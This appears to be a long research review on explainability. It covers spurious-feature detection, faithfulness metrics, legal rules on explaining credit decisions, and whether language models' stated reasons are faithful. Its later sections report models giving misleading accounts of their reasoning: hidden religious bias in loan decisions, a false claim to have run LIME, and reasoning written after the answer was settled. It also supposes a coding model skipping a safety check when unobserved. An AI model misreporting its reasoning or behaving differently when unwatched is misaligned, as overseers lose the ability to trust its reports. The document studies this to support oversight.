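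The researchers created the spurious correlations by selecting the training data. In one case, a model learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. Across faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations in step 4 were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, these step 4 correlations fell to around zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces.

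The same experiments show why finding information about an attribute inside a model isn't enough to show that the model relies on it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the internal activations of the hair-colour models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.982 for the biased model and 0.972 for the balanced one. Both models encoded sex almost equally well, but the balanced one had far higher accuracy on its worst-performing group.

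OSCAR's evidence is only a correlation between rankings, so the researchers also tried an intervention. They reduced the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and increased the weight of those linked to hair colour. For one network, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same map left it at 21% on average. This strongly supports OSCAR's map of that model. On chest X-rays, the same change made little difference, perhaps because the signs of sex are spread over much of the image.

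OSCAR requires a named attribute with labels, and images aligned well enough that a region represents the same thing in each. An overseer can therefore use it to see where a suspected shortcut might be, but not to discover shortcuts that no one has suspected.

Averages over a dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, make the comparison separately for each image, then sort the images into eight recurring patterns. They tested this on five image datasets with planted correlations. In one pattern for the hair-colour model, nine of the ten most typical images were misclassified, and most of them showed blond men. The patterns also predicted errors on new images. When the researchers ranked these images by their patterns' error rates, the riskiest 20% contained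 much more than 20% of all the errors.

This makes the patterns useful for deciding which images to inspect first, but the evidence that they identify the shortcut itself is weaker. If the marked regions contained the shortcut, hiding them should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Hiding the regions marked by the maps for whole patterns narrowed the gap for only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Achara and colleagues describe these masking tests as inconclusive because a masked image is unlike the training data. The mask also covered only an eighth of the image, so when the shortcut was the landscape behind a bird, most of the landscape remained visible.

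### Patterns in the data and patterns the model uses

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes the most complete procedure for finding an unknown spurious feature and confirming that a model relies on it. The procedure works on text and was tested mainly on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had established several shortcuts that these models use, so the researchers could check their results against something close to a known answer, although nobody had planted the shortcuts.

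UNMASK works in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. For this task it produced 625 suggestions, and 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate ones.
2. **Test the association.** The code runs on 5,000 labelled examples to find patterns that go with a particular label. An association must appear in one part of the data and again in a separate part. UNMASK then keeps the ten best patterns.
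3. **Screen the model.** UNMASK looks at examples where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong, and checks whether the model still chooses that label unusually often.
4. **Edit the pattern out.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
5. **Measure the shift.** UNMASK compares the probability that the model gives to the associated label before and after the edit. It confirms a pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and greater than 3 percentage points.

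All ten patterns passed the screening in step 3 for both models. After the edits, UNMASK confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs. Half of the patterns appear below. The odds ratio measures the association between pattern and label in the data. A value of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
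|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| One sentence has a word like "all", the other a word like "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| The first has "always", "all" or "every", the second "never", "none" or "no" | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

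Both models used the pattern with the smallest odds ratio in the table, but BERT also used a much stronger association to which RoBERTa did not measurably respond. Both had learned from the same data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

The last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava also cite as proof that a strong association may go unused, is less convincing. The average shift of −7.4 points is well past the threshold, so the pattern must have failed the test of statistical significance. It occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, which may have left too few examples to edit. It is also almost a special case of the pattern above it, which BERT did use. UNMASK may therefore have failed to confirm a pattern that the models do use.

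In film reviews, the strongest patterns were words such as "stupid" and "excellent". UNMASK could test 13 of them on BERT, and it confirmed none. The researchers had expected this, since such words are proper evidence of what the reviewer thinks. BERT may still rely on the words, though. An edit has to preserve the label, so it must replace "excellent" with other praise, and BERT apparently responds to both in the same way.

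For a model that detects toxic comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns. Six of them contain terms for religion, race or sexual orientation, and removing religious terms lowered BERT's estimate of toxicity by 43 points, which would be a serious finding for an overseer. But the largest shift, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic. UNMASK can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

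The edits are also imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so a shift may overstate what one pattern contributes. UNMASK can also find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most patterns of style, topic and meaning. Within that limit, its search is fairly good. In the toxicity data, a simple search for words associated with the labels returned only insults, while UNMASK found terms for six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, missing those for men and women.

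Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two steps on a benchmark for reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. In the benchmark's safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. A safety team would have good reason to investigate this pattern in the data, but it doesn't show whether any reward model relies on apologies. To find out, someone would have to edit the apologies out and compare the scores.

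### Finding a suspect and confirming it

In these experiments, attributions were more useful for finding possible spurious features than for confirming that a model relied on them. They worked best when researchers compared many maps or traced a prediction back to the training images. They were poor proof because they also marked features that the model ignored. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem had already ruled out a general guarantee for some of these methods. For text, the best source of new possible spurious features was a language model's list of candidate patterns, which is not a local explanation.

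Counterfactual edits confirmed which models relied on a spurious feature. Even the study of attribution maps used them for this, because its spurious score is computed from edited inputs. None of these studies tested sufficient rules, so they provide no evidence on how often such rules expose a planted feature.

It also matters whether the edit adds or removes the feature. The spurious score adds a feature to inputs that lack it, while UNMASK removes a feature from inputs that have it. For the patient in the scan example, removing the tag changes nothing, but adding it to scans the model had not flagged would immediately expose the model's reliance on it.

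## Can a faithfulness test say which explanation is right?

If two explanations of a decision conflict, an overseer could try to measure which is more faithful to the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality and treated faithfulness as the foundation for evaluating explanations. Most faithfulness tests change the input based on the explanation, run the model again and check whether the output responds as expected.

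### Three common tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three widely used tests. Let s(x) be the score the model gives to its original output, such as the probability of a flag. Two of the tests apply to a set of features R that an explanation picks out:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

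For a good explanation, the score should hardly fall when only R remains (low sufficiency) and should fall a lot when R is removed (high comprehensiveness). To apply these tests to an attribution, researchers usually take its k highest-scoring features as R.

The third test, infidelity, uses the attribution's scores φ directly:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input. The product φ·I is the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better because it means the predicted fall is closer to the actual one.

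For the hospital scan, s is 1 if the model flags the scan and 0 if it doesn't. Removing a feature means marking it as absent.

| Features in the explanation | Kept alone | Sufficiency (low is good) | Removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tag | flag | 0 | flag | 0 |
| opacity, fever | flag | 0 | flag | 0 |
| tag, opacity | flag | 0 | no flag | 1 |

The rival explanations {tag} and {opacity, fever} both have the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, so neither test distinguishes them. The sets {tag, opacity} and {tag, fever} both get perfect scores on the two tests, even though the tag guarantees the decision by itself. A perfect score for {tag, opacity} therefore doesn't mean that the opacity mattered more than the fever.

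Which explanation does best on infidelity depends on how many features the test removes at once. If it removes one at a time, the model's score never falls, so the attribution with zero infidelity gives every feature 0. If it always removes two, the flag clears only when the pair includes the tag, so the attribution with zero infidelity gives the tag 1 and the other features 0.

### How the tests conflict

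Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders, which is worse than a tie. In their example, the model gives a score of 20 to an input with four yes-or-no features, all present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three attributions, using the top two features of each for the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests.

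| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The first predicts the effect of every single removal exactly, but it has poor sufficiency because the model's score is just 1 when only features 1 and 2 are present. The third has high comprehensiveness for the same reason, since removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

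The proof shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had already found conflicting preferences among measures in practice. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for conflicts on five tabular datasets, with a linear model and a small neural network for each. They explained the models with Integrated Gradients and two methods that estimate SHAP scores, each with four different references, and added random scores as a control. They then ranked the explanations with three tests:

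- **Prediction gap.** Perturb the k highest-ranked features and measure how much the output changes.
- **Ablation.** Perturb the features in order of importance and measure how quickly the model's performance drops.
- **Topological distance.** Compare the overall shape of each set of explanations with the shapes of the others, and rank first the set that is most similar to the rest.

Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the rankings, but the top three explanations they list are the same, and in the same order, for the prediction gap and ablation on every dataset. The disagreement over the top three came entirely from the topological test, which measures an explanation's similarity to other explanations, not to the model. The researchers acknowledge that this test will probably rank a bad explanation highly if most of the candidates are bad.

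Barr and colleagues' other experiments give better reasons for concern. In one, they took the correct explanations of a linear model and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs. A good test should have given steadily worse scores as the share grew, but only ablation did. On a dataset of spam emails, one version of the prediction gap ranked random scores above an explanation from Integrated Gradients. The best-scoring reference also changed with k: one did best for values up to 11, another from 12 to 41 and a third after that. They found no theoretical basis for choosing k, so a provider could pick the value that favours its own explanation.

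### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these tests except the topological one change the input, and the changed inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. The score may then fall because of the edit itself, such as the blank rectangle left by painting over a tag. This objection applies especially to sufficiency tests, because they remove all but a few features.

One reply is to retrain the model, as a test called ROAR does. It removes the highest-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is familiar with inputs that have gaps, but it isn't the model that made the decision. In the hospital data, every scan from a portable machine carries the tag and no other scan does. After ROAR removes the tag, a new model can learn to use the type of machine instead. Accuracy then barely falls, so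 the tag looks unimportant even though the original model relied on it.

A developer can avoid that problem by training the original model on inputs with missing parts, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't.

Another reply is to fill the gap with realistic values. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, do this to measure how much one part of a credit record adds to what is known about default risk. When information about revolving credit, such as credit cards, is missing, they average over the balances and limits of applicants who are otherwise alike, rather than assume a balance of zero. They also treat balance, limit and utilization (the share of the limit in use) as one block, because changing only one of them would create an impossible record.

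The drawback is that the missing feature may be predictable from the remaining ones. Sudjianto and Burakov show that if two entries record the same late payment, each adds nothing once the other is known. The same would happen to the tag, because a realistic filling for a portable scan would restore it. Comprehensiveness would then be zero even for a model that used only the tag. An overseer could remove the tag and the machine type together, but the result would not show which of them the model used.

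### Tests against known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a case where they know the right answer. The studies of planted features did this for one feature at a time, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did it for every part of the input. They started with an existing dataset of computer-drawn birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an image unlike those the model was trained on.

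They turned the birds into black silhouettes, then converted each silhouette into a sequence of distances from its centre to its outline. They also made a table of three numerical features. For the images and sequences, the correct importance of a part is the change in the model's output when only that part is removed. For the table, it is the change in output when a feature drops by one of 100 equal steps.

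They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The table below gives the average similarity to the correct answer for seven of them, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE hides random parts of the input, and LORE derives importance from simple rules it learns near the input.

| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
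| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

The measures disagreed even though the correct explanation was known. LIME ranked last on the silhouettes by similarity, but first on a second measure, which tests how well the scores separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.93 on that measure, while the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME worked with regions that separated the bird from the background, so it highlighted the bird but often assigned importance to the wrong parts of it.

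The test on tabular data suited the plain gradient, which scored almost perfectly, because a drop of one step in 100 is the kind of tiny change that the gradient measures. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME used zero as their reference, which is usually much further from the feature's actual value. KernelSHAP's score on the outlines also depends on its settings, because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

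The "correct answer" therefore depends on how we define importance. If we measured importance in the scan by removing one part at a time, all three features would score zero. We have to choose a definition even for a linear model. Barr and colleagues defined a feature's true importance as its weight times its value, so an explanation that reported only the weights would count as wrong.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say their results should complement evaluations in real applications, not replace them. The best method differed across their own three kinds of data, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking on an unrelated model. Poor results are more informative. If a method can't identify the parts that matter in a simple silhouette, an overseer needs separate evidence before trusting it on an X-ray.

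### Why the purpose has to decide

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many conflicts between tests are not errors. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features doesn't. {tag} could mean that the tag was enough to produce the flag, which is true, or that the flag depended on the tag, which is false. {opacity, fever} is also true on the first reading and false on the second. Sufficiency checks the first reading and comprehensiveness checks the second, so the two explanations tied.

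Their framework describes a test by three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν,

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ rates the model's response to one comparison ω, and A combines the ratings. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of the eight appear here.

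| Test | Comparison | Favourable result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | The score falls more for groups with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls | Single result |
| Prediction gap, important features | Top features perturbed | The output changes | Average |
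| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | Single result |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All but the top features perturbed | The output stays the same | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of the differences between faithfulness tests arise because the general requirement that an explanation be accurate is incomplete, and each test completes it differently. They also consider two other possible sources of conflict. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might agree on what to measure and measure it badly. Their conclusion is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but less so for some of Barr and colleagues' results, because a test that ranks random scores above a real explanation is probably just a bad test.

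If the requirement is incomplete, the missing choices have to come from outside it. Shanklin and colleagues draw on the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of disclosure. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and help applicants learn where they fell short or notice errors in their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still applies.

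The official interpretation in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets out what a notice has to contain:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A notice may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help.
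- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

Lenders may choose how to select the reasons. One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score. Another is to compare the applicant with the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

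Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the stated reasons for a credit refusal when the model is more complex than a scorecard, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They measure the gap between the two in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default) and divide it among the features using Shapley's formula, with that profile as the only reference. The features that contribute most to the gap become the stated reasons.

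Nair and colleagues give an example with simulated data on 50,000 customers and ten features. Their model refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. A short credit history accounts for 59.5% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 31.2%. A second applicant has a risk of 85.8%, and the two largest contributions are both measures of late payment. When they treat related features as one factor, late payments account for 75.7% of the gap and credit history for 30.2%, while balances push slightly the other way. A notice with two reasons would therefore mention the second applicant's credit history only if the bank grouped the features. Grouping also avoids many of the unrealistic profiles that come from changing closely related features separately.

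Shanklin and colleagues work out which faithfulness test this procedure implies. Suppose there are m factors and a notice N names k of them. The test replaces a group of factors D with the reference values, records how far the log-odds fall, and notes what share of the named factors was in the group. The notice's score is

Corr(s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D|/k),

with each group weighted in proportion to 1/[C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)], where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. The notice with the highest score is always one that the bank's procedure would choose. If the bank used this test to check its own notices, they would pass automatically, so a regulator would need some other evidence.

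Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the law and its purposes support the choices in the test. They favour a reference profile close to the passing standard. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, the first official method uses people near the passing score, and applicants need to know what they lacked. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration sets every feature at the 75th percentile, which gives a risk of only 1.6%. However, the second official method compares the applicant with everyone, so the law permits but does not require a reference near the passing standard.

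Even among people near the passing score, the choice of comparison group can change the explanation. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their revolving credit. Under the same model, the applicant's main problem was the late payment in a comparison with a broad sample of people who had just passed, but revolving credit in a comparison with those who had passed despite similar late payments.

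A faithfulness test also doesn't settle how an explanation should treat interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each on its own.

| Factor | Contribution under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
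| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help more. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't a complete answer. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied if either factor was bad. Improving only one would then achieve nothing, so a notice based on single changes would credit neither, as happened with the tag. The bank's procedure would again give each factor 2, so its scores would be the same whether the penalty required both factors to be bad or only one. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open.

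### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation that uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the original Act, the right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A further paragraph, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide one.

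The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which an Austrian court found insufficient under the GDPR.

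A court-appointed expert thought the woman whom the company had scored should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could check the information. With all of this, she could have tested the explanation herself.

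The CJEU recognised a narrower right. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but need not disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets are at issue, closed proceedings are possible.

Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's phrase about "the logic involved" specifies a faithfulness test. The "main elements" of a decision could be the features that were enough to produce it or the features it depended on. These readings give different answers for the hospital scan. A person who receives only a description of the procedure usually can't check either reading. A data-protection authority is better placed to check, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs for its work.

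## What if a language model's stated reasons conflict with other explanations?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if asked. These self-explanations come from the model under examination, while attributions, rules and counterfactuals usually come from a separate method that tests the model. The features are also different, and can be words, facts in the prompt such as an applicant's income, or steps in the model's own reasoning.

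Suppose a language model flagged scans for the hospital and wrote, "I flagged this scan because the patient has an opacity and a fever." If it behaved like the small scan model, the sentence would be true as a sufficient rule but false as a claim about what the decision depended on. Ordinary wording seldom makes clear which of these is meant, so a stated reason can conflict with another explanation and still be right, although models also give reasons that are wrong on any reading.

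### Self-explanations against external methods

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* had Claude-4.6-Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B match database records and explain their answers with importance scores and counterfactuals. The ten datasets covered items such as cameras, watches and invented books. The study also tested external methods on the same decisions. These methods altered the records and reran the model many times. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record into one of the two being compared until the answer changes.

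When the features were whole fields, such as a product's name or price, 63% to 81% of the models' own counterfactuals reversed the answer, compared with 82% to 100% for the external methods. The researchers checked the importance scores with an ablation test, which removes the highest-scoring features first. The self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 and the external methods scored below 0.1, where lower is better.

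Part of the gap in counterfactuals comes from how each method produces them. CERTA keeps changing a record until the answer reverses, so its counterfactuals should rarely fail, whereas a model that writes its own gets one attempt and can't test it. An overseer still has to account for the 19% to 37% of self-written counterfactuals that were false.

The models' scores also depended on the prompt. The researchers tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with ten worked examples. For the same decision, the rankings from different prompts had a correlation of about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models.

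The researchers then asked the models how they had produced their explanations, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formula, though some of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records. Claude consistently replied that it had roughly compared the fields and had not run the full LIME procedure. Claude's account is the most believable, but it is also a self-explanation, so it needs checking like the others.

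External methods take a lot of computation for language models because every altered record requires another run. The study's hybrid method, Ellmer, asks the model for importance scores with all three prompts, keeps the features that appear most often near the top, and lets an external method search only among those. It came close to the quality of the external methods while using between a tenth and a hundredth of the text. That saving makes sense for a database team, but it carries a risk for an overseer because the search could miss a spurious feature that the model leaves out of its own explanations.

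A counterfactual that reverses the answer may still reveal little. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to make simple predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million given its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They ran each model on every combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse its answer. When OpenAI's o3 had to say what would make a cheaper house pass $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is true, but it doesn't show which feature mattered or how much of it was needed.

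When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the models' decisions, the models usually changed too little. On a task about predicting income, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36% on average. For one model, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers don't explain the failures. An overseer can check a model's counterfactual by running it through the model, but should use a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the result.

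### A loan decision with a proper reason

A stated reason takes more work to test because it doesn't come with an edited input. The overseer has to choose a fact in the prompt, change it, and see whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention that fact.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. Two applications had identical financial details and differed in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved one and rejected the other, and it did not cite religion in either case. It discussed the debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the application it rejected and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the one it approved.

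An auditor who read only the rejection would have found nothing wrong with it, since a loan officer should consider debt. The edit shows that the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio was the same in both versions. However, a single pair is weak evidence, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt and the researchers ran each version only once.

The researchers therefore repeated the edit on 2,500 applications. If religion made no difference, the added sentence should turn rejections into approvals about as often as it turns approvals into rejections. Instead, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is about 90 extra approvals. An imbalance this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Religion appeared in the reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had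 changed. So the model's decisions depend on religion across these applications, but an overseer who wanted to know whether religion affected one applicant's decision would have to run both versions of that application many times.

Arcuschin and colleagues did not have to suspect religion in advance, because a language model read 30 of the inputs, without seeing the decisions, and suggested concepts that might matter. It also wrote instructions for adding and removing each concept. The researchers then tested the concepts on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. They reported a concept if its effect was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of concepts tested, and if the tested model cited it in its reasoning for no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

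In hiring, the reported effects were between about 3 and 5 percentage points. Several models favoured women, several favoured applicants with names that suggested they were Black, and one favoured Spanish speakers. About a third of the effects reported across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some are less certain than others. Some edits also produced unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. The method also can't show whether a factor is improper, and some factors, such as speaking Spanish, are good qualifications for certain jobs.

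Sometimes a model's answer to an edited prompt contradicts the reason it gave for its original answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma. If the principle had determined the first choice, the model would have chosen to continue in the second case too.

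### Admissions, omissions and verified dependence

It is hard to decide whether an explanation "mentions" a fact, and studies use different rules, often with another language model as the judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the judge first quotes every passage that refers to a planted hint, then decides whether the model didn't mention the hint, noticed it without using it, or used it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has a separate category for a model that uses the hint only to check an answer it had already reached on clinical grounds.

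Arcuschin and colleagues count a concept as cited even if the model says it was "not a factor". A model that denied considering religion but changed its decision when the religion in the input changed would therefore count as having cited religion. An overseer would probably consider that denial worse than not mentioning religion at all. Counting rules like this one make omission rates from different studies hard to compare.

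The rates also depend on which cases the researchers count. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 100 questions with and without a hint. It switched to the hinted answer on 58, already gave that answer without the hint on 37, and did not give the hinted answer on 5. Only the 58 switches prove that the hint changed the answer, so only those cases can prove that the stated reasons left out a decisive influence. On the 37, the hint might have been enough by itself to produce the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

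| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model admits using a fact | A good reason to test that fact | Whether the answer would have been different without it |
| The reasons omit the fact | Nothing by itself | Whether the fact had no effect or an unstated one |
| Changing the fact reliably changes the answer | The decision depends on the fact | Whether the fact is a proper ground |
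| The answer changes and the reasons omit the fact | The stated reasons are incomplete | Whether the omission was deliberate |

If a coding model writes that it will skip a safety check because nobody will look at the result, a safety team should take that seriously at once. But to learn whether the lack of review caused the behaviour, the team would have to run the model again after telling it that someone will look. If the model skips the check without mentioning review, the lack of review may still have caused the behaviour. A stated reason is most valuable when nobody had suspected it, because the team then knows what to change in the input.

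### Removing steps of reasoning

Researchers can also treat each step of the written reasoning as a feature, remove it, and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with four models on artificial tasks. When a film review contained conflicting opinions, removing a step changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. The paper calls the first three models' reasoning on ordinary tasks "decorative". That may be too harsh, because the remaining steps may have been enough to produce the same answer, just as the tag and the medical signs were each enough for the scan.

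Removing part of a model's reasoning can also make the reasoning seem more important than it is. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning short, and even more changed when they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length. Without any reasoning, this model almost always chooses to speak, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Painting over a tag causes the same problem by leaving a blank rectangle. Decisions based on the first half of the real reasoning were closer to the originals than decisions based on filler, so the content did have a modest influence.

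A model's stated reasoning may barely change when its answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as when the answer stayed the same. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed by a statistically significant amount. Overall similarity is a crude measure, since one changed step could account for the new answer, but an overseer comparing the two texts might well struggle to find that step.

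### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also compare a model's stated reasons with its internal activity. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something such as the model's final answer from that activity. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written any reasoning. The model then worked through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. The model had probably settled on its answer already, though its written reasoning suggested it was still deciding. On another question, the probe reached 90% confidence only after the model had considered each choice, so the model doesn't always settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning.

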